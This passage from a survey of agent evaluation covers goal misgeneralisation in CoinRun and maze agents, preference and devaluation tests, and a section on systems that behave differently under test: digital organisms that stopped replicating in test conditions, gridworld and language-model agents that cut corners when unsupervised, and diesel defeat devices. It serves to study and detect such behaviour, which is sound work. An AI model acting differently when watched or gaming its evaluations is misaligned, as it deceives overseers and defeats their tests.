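Where the theorem applies, "contains" means only that an outsider could reconstruct the environment's probabilities from the policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses the information to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right opening move for each goal would also satisfy the theorem. Whether a network plans is a question for research on its internals.

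*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully see. The extended result requires a failure rate below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that don't randomise. The evaluator can ask the robot to choose between succeeding at the ramp several times running and failing several times running. If the true probability of success is 0.7, a perfect agent would rather attempt three successes (34%) than one failure (30%), but would rather attempt one failure than four successes (24%). Those two choices place the probability between about 0.68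 and 0.72.

The extension to hidden states covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. Its best strategy after the opening move is to wander at random until the required events have happened. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for slowness, and that it does fail in general if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. Real robots work under time pressure and rely on sensor data, so we can't yet conclude much about them from this part of the theorem.

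### Predicting an agent somewhere new

For safety, the evaluator mainly wants to know what the agent will do in untested conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far existing behaviour can settle this under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximising, that the agent does maximise it according to its own world model, and that this model is correct about what each decision leads to in the training environment. The observer lacks only the rest of the world model.

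Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In training, two patients in five have good blood pressure, and the system has learned exactly how each treatment turns out. Doctors then want to use it for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The researchers describe two world models that agree on everything in the training data. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the system has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

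An observer can infer from the data that the system must rate treatment 1 somewhere between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than treatment 0. Because that range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision, and it is easier to meet when the new situation was already common in training. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair.

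This limit is consistent with Amin and Singh's work because their observer can watch the agent in each new environment, whereas Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can predict without watching it there. For the warehouse robot, the critical condition is an aisle where the beacon is on and the inspector has visibly left. If that combination never came up in training, the bounds don't rule out either speed, so the evaluator has to set up the aisle and see what the robot does.

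## Changing the environment to find out which goal an agent pursues

An agent's behavior in a single environment usually fits several goals, so an evaluator who wants to know which one it pursues has to build other environments. Suppose a delivery robot was trained only at a site where the packing bench stood under a green lamp in the north corner. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the goals that would have earned high reward in training. Here they include reaching the bench, reaching the lamp and reaching the north corner.
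2. Build environments in which those goals call for different actions, for example by hanging the lamp in the south and moving the bench to the east.
3. Check that the robot is still competent there. It should avoid the shelves and arrive somewhere in about the usual time.
4. Run many rollouts, count where the robot goes, and compare the count with what a robot indifferent to the bench would score by accident.

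If the robot competently drives to the lamp, it shows *goal misgeneralisation*. Researchers have mostly studied this in video games and mazes, where a new environment is very easy to create.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

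Counting coins alone would hide this result, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down-right, without looking at the screen, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from dodging monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues had set a baseline for their own agents by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent ran into it anyway.

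The coin stood next to a wall in training, so the agent might have learned to reach the wall instead of to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

The network's internals suggested a different goal. It had two outputs, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin did not significantly change it. Someone who looked only at the critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

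In the keys-and-chests task, the agent moves through a maze collecting keys. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped the agent earn more reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the rollout trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Langosco and colleagues describe the key-collecting as routine but give no rate for it, so the result is harder to weigh than the wall result. It does show that a wrong goal need not match the reward perfectly in training, since collecting keys was only a means of opening chests.

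### Incompetence or a different goal

An agent may miss the coin because it can no longer play the game, in which case the miss is no evidence of its goal. Langosco and colleagues give the example of changing the contrast of the game's picture, which can leave an agent unable to play at all. In their CoinRun results, they count an agent that dies or gets stuck as a failure of capability, and one that misses the coin but still reaches the end as having the wrong goal.

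They also tried a formal version of the distinction on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated the probability of each path under two assumptions. The first is that an agent is heading for some square, with every square equally likely to be the target. The second is that the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of square directly in front of it. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

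| Scripted behaviour | Misfit, goal-seeking agent | Misfit, device | Probability of goal-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Knows one route and wanders at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The method classifies the misdirected agent's path as goal-seeking and the lost agent's path as not. The devices are a weak alternative explanation, though, because they respond to only one square. A device that responded to the whole maze might predict the paths much better. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so experimenters usually rely on simpler checks, such as how long the agent takes to reach a destination.

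### Whose categories?

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the line blocked the way. The obvious explanation is that the agent had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation. Shrinking the picture for the network made the line vanish about half the time and the gem only a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze with pure colours and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, here, its training levels. Each agent then ran on the same 1,000 test levels. Trained agents took 4 steps on average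 to reach an object, against 96 for random movement, so they could easily tell which agents had lost competence. Because an agent on its way to one object crossed an invisible one about 20% of the time, they counted 80% as a full preference.

Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, and the network receives the red, green and blue parts of the picture separately. Some agents had probably learned to find the yellow line in the green part and others in the red part. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the gem and the red line.

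The evaluators' categories, "colour" and "shape", did not quite describe what the agents had learned. This weakens the first step of the procedure, because evaluators list candidate goals in human terms, which may not match the agent's goal. Also, if agents trained by the same procedure with different random seeds can learn different goals, testing one agent provides little evidence about another.

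### A preference test with 276 pairs

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the forced choice to a larger set of objects and training histories. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes, gaining one point for reaching a goal object and losing a tenth of a point for each step that doesn't reach one. The twelve objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). One agent trained on each object. Copies of each agent then trained on a second object, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents and brought the main analysis to 108.

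For testing, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent for 100 rollouts with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. During training, the 108 agents had seen only one object at a time, so they were never rewarded for choosing consistently between two.

They nevertheless chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the formula behind chess ratings:

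P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73% of these held-out cases. That figure includes 190 further agents that trained with decoy objects present, and it excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points.

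One score per object can work this well only if the preferences form a rough ranking, meaning an agent that picks A over B and B over C also tends to pick A over C. This is evidence against agents behaving erratically outside their training environments. It is weaker evidence that they plan towards a goal, because a network that turned towards whatever produced the strongest response in its visual filters would also rank objects consistently.

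The agents generally preferred shape to colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. Crosses attracted them most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, preferred crosses to red things. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red things and showed little preference for diamonds. Brown and Young attribute the general pattern to their type of network, which earlier studies had found to favour shape. Given the results with colour channels, an evaluator shouldn't expect either preference to carry over to a new system.

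Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it developed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

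### Predicting preferences from the training record

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. In a simplified form, which leaves out interactions between features, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. The model gives the agent a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−v)) of reaching an object that is alone in the maze. Training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape until v reaches a ceiling, 1/τ. Each feature i gains

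(1/τ − v) × sᵢ / (s_colour + s_shape)

where v is the object's value before that stage of training, and s is a feature's *salience*, or how readily the network learns it. The fitted τ is 0.698, which puts the ceiling at 1.43 and the chance of reaching the goal at about 81%. The fitted saliences are roughly 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. Starting every value at zero, the simplified model gives these results:

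| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

When the second stage begins, red is already worth 0.81, so the red cross is only 0.63 below the ceiling. Crosses gain two thirds of that and end up with less than half the value they would have had without the first stage. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

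The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 87.71% of the time, compared with 77.28% for a version given only the last training stage. A version given both stages without their order reached 87.10%, so including the order improved predictions only slightly, although order did affect the agents. Brown and Young also fitted the model to agents with one training stage and used it to predict agents with two. Its average error was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from assigning equal odds to every outcome.

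Evaluators can use this result to choose tests. If the delivery robot was once trained to follow a red cart, the evaluator should put a red cart in some of the test environments, even if the cart has nothing to do with the robot's present job. It is much less clear how far the numbers would apply to other systems, because Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single seed per agent.

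### Outcome devaluation

Preference tests show which object an agent heads for, but not whether it goes there because of the outcome it expects. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) examined this question in rats. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test where the lever produced nothing, rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

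The control group rules out a general drop in pressing caused by acquiring an aversion. Withholding food during the test is just as important because it means the rat never experiences a press followed by the food it now dislikes, as Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. To press less, the rat has to combine what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

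Long practice can turn the same action into a habit that persists after the reward is devalued, but the amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether this happens. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when rats press freely over long sessions. When a 30-second tone signalled that pressing might produce food, and half of the tones brought none, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

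A policy with frozen weights can't go through the middle phase of this experiment because it learns nothing between training and test. An evaluator can work around this in a few ways.

The simplest method works when the policy takes its goal as an input. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes such a model, in which goal-directed behaviour uses the same machinery as habitual behaviour but has the goal as an additional input. The evaluator can then change only the goal, as with the warehouse robot's job sheet. Another method is possible if the policy has memory, because it could encounter the worthless outcome early in a rollout and retain that information for later.

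For other policies, the evaluator would have to unfreeze a copy's weights and train it briefly. In CoinRun, that copy could start each rollout beside the coin and lose points for touching it. The evaluator would then freeze the weights again and return the agent to the start of a normal level. An agent that sets off as usual and swerves only when it gets close to the coin has probably just learned a new reflex. Because the same weights control everything the agent does, the extra training could also disrupt the rest of its behaviour. Adams and Dickinson's control accounts for this by having a second copy lose points for touching some other object, so the evaluator uses only the difference between the two copies as evidence.

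*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, a study of rats with two levers, uses a convenient score for the result: presses for the devalued reward are subtracted from presses for the other reward, and the difference is divided by total presses. Ten presses for the devalued reward and thirty for the other give a score of 0.5, while a pure habit gives about zero.

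Neither result is conclusive. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an agent can pass without planning if it uses a *successor representation*, a stored estimate of how often each later situation follows from the present one. The agent calculates the value of an action by multiplying those estimates by current rewards, so when the food loses its value, pressing the lever does too, without any search through possible futures. To distinguish this from planning, an evaluator could change where an action leads instead of what the outcome is worth, which would make the stored estimates out of date.

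Failing the test doesn't prove that a behavior is habitual either. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight training sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31, so the early failures can't be the result of long practice.

Researchers have run the test on computer models of animal learning. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated agent that learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine for a reward of 1. The reward then changes to −1, and the agent goes back to the lever. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that reproducing the rats' results has become a key check on such models. But their designers build in both habits and goals, so success shows little about what an ordinary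 deep network learns by itself.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the full design on a deep reinforcement learning policy. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) still only proposes a machine version, in which the experimenter either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. It also warns that devaluation tasks are simple enough to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone rules out very few explanations. The keys-and-chests experiment comes fairly close to the full design. The agent collects surplus keys even though they are worthless and it can see on the screen that there are too few chests for them.

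### Searching for revealing environments

In all these experiments, somebody had to guess which wrong goal the agent might have learned before building an environment to expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates part of this work. It searches for levels with high *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets.

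Ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, this agent counts as fully trained. In that 1% of levels, however, its regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) may be close to 1. An adversary that picks levels with high regret will keep choosing them, and the agent can improve only by learning the intended goal.

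Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same space. The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find the revealing levels and the reward is correct in them.

They tested the idea in three mazes, varying the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training, agents that had mostly seen cheese in one corner kept going to that corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. Variety can also help without covering every case; *Goal Misgeneralization*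 (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere.

The adversaries lowered these thresholds. One kind stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and a more advanced kind, ACCEL, also made small random edits to produce similar levels. When 1% of levels were revealing, every version prevented the wrong goal in the corner maze. ACCEL performed best when given the highest possible score in each level, and it then remained robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

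The highest possible score is usually unknown in practice, so a simpler estimate of regret uses the best score the agent has achieved in that level. This estimate failed badly in keys and chests. An agent rarely does well by chance when keys are plentiful and chests are scarce, so the estimated regret stayed low and the adversary passed over the levels that would have exposed the problem. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

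An evaluator could run the same search on a trained policy, without changing its weights, to find levels where it scores far below the best possible. High regret alone would not identify the goal, since a robot stuck behind a shelf also has high regret. The evaluator would also have to check the policy's competence and where it was heading.

For some policies, researchers can find the goal faster by reading the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no checks that a person can read. If no check depends on where the goal is, the agent can't be steering by it, even if it reliably gets there. In a case study on a small grid world called DistShift, Marton saw from the tree that the policy had learned a wrong goal, confirmed this by moving the goal, and then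 retrained the policy in varied layouts. Trees suit inputs that consist of a few meaningful quantities. A policy that works from camera images has no such list of checks, so researchers have to look for its goals in other ways, as they have with a network trained to find cheese in a maze.

### Goals that nobody tested

Software can also help list the candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm from the company Aligned AI to compare images from training with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. The images from those 50 levels carried no reward information. The algorithm produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose between them, an agent trained on the chosen one got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% before. The algorithm is proprietary, and its two candidates were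 the ones the experimenters had in mind when they moved the coin.

Rare cases are hard to anticipate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels will also miss a wrong goal if no training level reveals it and the permitted edits can't create a level that does.

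Even a large set of tests covers only the features its designers chose to vary. The objects in Brown and Young's 276 pairs differ in colour and shape and appear in random places. An agent that always went to the object nearer the top of the maze would reach each one first about half the time, so the results would show no preference.

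## Testing for behaviour that changes when the system is being tested

Brown and Young varied the colour, shape and position of the objects in their mazes, but every maze was still a test. Any rollout that researchers set up to learn how a system behaves outside testing is itself a test. If test rollouts share some feature that live ones lack, a system can respond to that feature, pass every test and behave differently in use. Evolved computer programs and cars have both done this without anything like a plan.

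### Digital organisms that stopped replicating

Charles Ofria works with digital organisms, small computer programs that compete to copy themselves and make occasional random errors in the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when he tried to stop them from getting faster.

An organism could speed up its execution, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to screen out every mutation that raised the replication rate. After each mutation, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself when alone in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest.

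Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognised those inputs, so mutants that replicated quickly everywhere else appeared not to replicate.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept climbing because organisms now randomly performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and those that passed went on to replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally replaced the separate test with a system that tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

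The first stage of this story supports one of the four explanations for the warehouse robot's driving, the learned response to a cue. The learning took place across generations rather than within one organism, but it worked in much the same way. Variants that stopped on the test inputs survived, and evolution cannot plan ahead. The behaviour also counts as deception in the functional sense, because it became common only by making fast organisms look slow to the observer, which here was the measuring rule.

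In the second stage, organisms perform a task at random, with the same probability inside and outside the test, so they aren't responding to being tested. They can pass because the system measures each mutant only once. With ten independent measurements, an organism that performs the task half the time would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts. Selection would then favour performing the task less often, since an organism that performs it 5% of the time would pass all ten 60% of the time.

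Lehman and colleagues give no figures for this case, which is one of 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. The case shows that selection can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does.

### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small environment in which an agent can see whether it is being supervised. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. A short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile, and a longer one avoids it. Each rollout has a 50% chance of having a supervisor, determined at the start. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when a supervisor is present, but none otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time, so they also keep a hidden score that deducts 30 points for stepping on the tile whether or not a supervisor is present.

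The long route earns 41 points and the short one 47, or 17 after the deduction, according to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*. Those totals give the following averages:

| Policy | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always short | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
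| Long if supervised, short if not | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

In this environment, the policy that earns the most reward switches its behaviour depending on whether the supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on their environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden scores wherever these differed from the reward. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm can learn about a score it never receives. Switching in this environment is not evidence of planning, because a learned response to the sight of the supervisor is enough to explain it.

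Several groups reran the environment in 2026. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) came closest to the original, using DDQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Over ten random seeds, the ordinary agent again exploited the missing punishment.

They also tested a remedy in which the agent first learned in a version of the environment where the supervisor was always present. In the full environment, whenever the agent received an unexpected reward, the algorithm trained two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scored both using the agent's current estimates of reward, and discarded the experience if including it lowered the score. The algorithm discarded the experience of crossing the tile without punishment, because the current estimates still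 assigned a penalty to the tile. Agents trained this way did about as well on the hidden score as agents trained on it directly.

Language models also failed, but not because they were sensitive to supervision. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on a text version of the grid, without training them on it or describing the goal. All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. Gallego's models, which had a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, also had a median hidden score of 17, the value of always taking the short route.

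The gap between visible and hidden scores can't distinguish these two problems, because it depends only on how often the agent crosses the tile unsupervised. The gap is 15 points for both "always short" and the policy that switches. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged a visible score of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39, a gap of 14.70.

The level of the scores is more informative. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models on the task with reinforcement learning. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one. They interpret this as the same exploit persisting at a larger scale. But an agent that always takes the short route can average at most about 32 on the visible score and 17 on the hidden one. If the model took one of the two routes without detours, its scores imply that it took the short route in every unsupervised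 rollout and the long one in about two thirds of supervised rollouts. Training had apparently begun to produce the switching policy. The figures are approximate and the run stopped before it fully converged, so confirming this would require separate scores for supervised and unsupervised rollouts.

Leike and colleagues suggest penalising an agent according to the *mutual information* between its actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Evaluators can also use this quantity as a test score. An agent that always takes the same route scores 0 bits, one that always takes one route when supervised and the other when unsupervised scores 1 bit, and the 14-billion-parameter model scores about 0.46 bits on the estimate above.

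They also suggest randomised inspection. Suppose each rollout has a probability q of including an inspection, and the agent can't tell which rollouts do. The short route is then worth 47 − 30q on average. Once q exceeds 0.2, the long route is worth more, so the agent has no incentive to take the short one as long as the inspections stay hidden.

### Defeat devices and robust cleanness

Leike and colleagues compare their environment to the diesel emissions scandal. To sell a new car model in Europe, a manufacturer had to test it on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed 20-minute sequence of speeds driven on laboratory rollers (a dynamometer). The rules also fixed other conditions, including the temperature. Several manufacturers installed defeat devices, which recognised the official test and kept emissions within the rules while it lasted (Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns, 2019, *Doping Tests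 for Cyber-Physical Systems*). On the road, emissions were often much higher.

A defeat device is an example of the first of the four explanations, a fixed reflex that an engineer wrote into a narrow controller. The car has no goal, and any intention to deceive belonged to people at the manufacturer. Because the software is proprietary, outside testers have only black-box access, and Biewer and colleagues developed a test for this situation.

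They use a property called *robust cleanness*, which requires inputs close to the standard test to give outputs close to those of the standard test. A contract sets out what "close" means. It specifies the standard inputs, a distance between inputs (d_In), a distance between outputs (d_Out), and a tolerance for each (κ_in and κ_out). Let i be the standard input sequence, with output o, and let i′ be any other sequence, with output o′. If the system always responds in the same way to the same inputs, it is robustly clean when, at every time k,

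if d_In(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κ_in for all j ≤ k, then d_Out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κ_out

The requirement stops applying once the inputs differ by more than the tolerance, so the choice of distance matters a great deal. For the car, Biewer and colleagues compared only speeds, so two drives at the same speeds are at distance zero even if the temperature differs. Leaving something out of the distance means assuming that it shouldn't affect emissions much. An evaluator of the warehouse robot could use a distance that compares the positions of people and shelves but ignores the beacon, in which case a robot that slows only for the beacon would violate the contract.

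Real systems vary from run to run, so the full definition has two parts. Every output under the changed inputs must be close to some output that the standard test can produce, and every output that the standard test can produce must have a close counterpart under the changed inputs. A single drive can expose a violation of the first part, which proves that the car broke the contract. Passing any number of tests can't prove that the car meets the contract, because confirming the second part would require seeing everything the car could have done, and each drive shows only one outcome.

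The test procedure builds each test step by step:

1. If the system has no output waiting, choose the next input and send it.
2. When the system produces an output, compare it with the outputs that the contract allows after everything that has happened so far.
3. If the output falls outside that set, stop and report a failure.
4. Otherwise continue to a preset length, then report a pass.

For a car, this means 1,180 speeds, one per second, followed by a single output, the average amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. Because nobody can drive a planned cycle exactly, the software generates the cycle in advance, a person drives it, and the software checks the result against the speeds the person actually drove.

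Biewer and colleagues tried this on a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia, with tolerances of 15 km/h for speed and 180 mg/km for NOx.

| Cycle | Change from the standard cycle | NOx (mg/km) | CO₂ (g/km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 180 | 189 | Reference |
| Power | Harder acceleration at four points, 1.5 instead of 0.94 m/s² | 204 | 186 | Pass |
| Sine | Speed swings up to 5 km/h above and below the standard | 584 | 182 | Fail |

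The sine cycle more than tripled NOx emissions, and the increase of 404 mg/km was far outside the tolerance. CO₂, which roughly tracks the fuel burned, fell slightly, so the car wasn't simply working harder overall. The result doesn't establish that the software recognised the standard cycle. The sine cycle makes the car speed up and slow down about every 13 seconds, and the exhaust cleaning may just work badly under those conditions. A tester could drive the standard cycle's speeds on a closed track. If NOx rose there too, the car would be responding to something about the laboratory other than the speeds.

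Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) used a program to help **choose which cycle to drive**. They first ran six road tests with two diesel Audi A6 cars, one approved in 2020 and its successor from 2021, recording data once a second. They predicted the NOx emitted at a given speed and acceleration by averaging the NOx readings recorded at similar values. The program then searched for cycles on which a car was likely to fail. It repeatedly made random changes to a cycle, always staying within 15 km/h of the standard one, and kept the changes that brought the predicted result closer to a violation. It occasionally kept other changes too, to avoid getting stuck.

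For the 2020 car, the predicted emissions were 86 mg/km on the standard cycle and 182 mg/km on the worst cycle the search found. The difference of 96 mg/km exceeded the tolerance of 88. For the 2021 car, the predicted emissions were 9 mg/km on the standard cycle and no more than 11 mg/km on any cycle found in 100 separate searches, a difference well within the tolerance of 40.

These are predictions, and the researchers left driving the new cycles for future work. The method would also miss a defeat device, because all the recordings come from the road. The figure of 86 is what the 2020 car would be expected to emit on the standard cycle if it behaved as it does on the road. If its software cleaned the exhaust better in the laboratory, neither the 86 nor the 182 would reflect that. Comparing the predicted 86 with a real laboratory measurement would be a more direct test.

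### How many test episodes are enough

Some behaviour escapes testing simply because it is rare. If a system does something in a fraction p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p

| How often the behaviour occurs | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
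|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour when testing finds none. If no misbehaviour appears in 3,000 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day would misbehave about ten times a day. Repeating an identical simulation with a policy that doesn't randomise adds no evidence, because each run gives the same result.

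These numbers apply only if the behaviour can occur in the test. If a cue is present in a fraction c of test episodes and the behaviour follows it with probability b, the rate in testing is c × b. If the test never contains the cue, c is zero and no number of episodes will reveal the behaviour. For example, the warehouse robot that speeds only when the beacon is off would pass a million rollouts with the beacon on.

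Including the right cue can greatly reduce the number of test episodes needed, but the evaluator first has to suspect that cue. Suppose a cue appears in 1 of 1,000 live episodes and triggers the behaviour half the time. An evaluator who copies live conditions needs about 6,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If every test episode contains the cue, five are enough.

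Episodes in which a safety rule never applied shouldn't count either. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and must visit a reset square if it ever visits a trigger square. Two eight-move paths both satisfy this specification. One visits the trigger square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the trigger square, so the reset rule never applies. Bacchiani's method detects this by checking whether a successful run would still satisfy the specification if resetting were impossible. For the warehouse robot, the relevant rollouts are those in which a person came within two metres. If this happened in only 60 of 3,000 clean rollouts, the robot could still be breaking the rule about 5% of the time when it applies.

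### Comparing test and live behaviour

A test site usually differs from a live one in many ways at once. The floor may be cleaner, the lighting brighter and a beacon switched on. To find out which difference affects the system's behaviour, an evaluator should change one suspected cue at a time and keep everything else the same. In a simulator, the evaluator can start two rollouts from an identical state and switch the beacon off in one.

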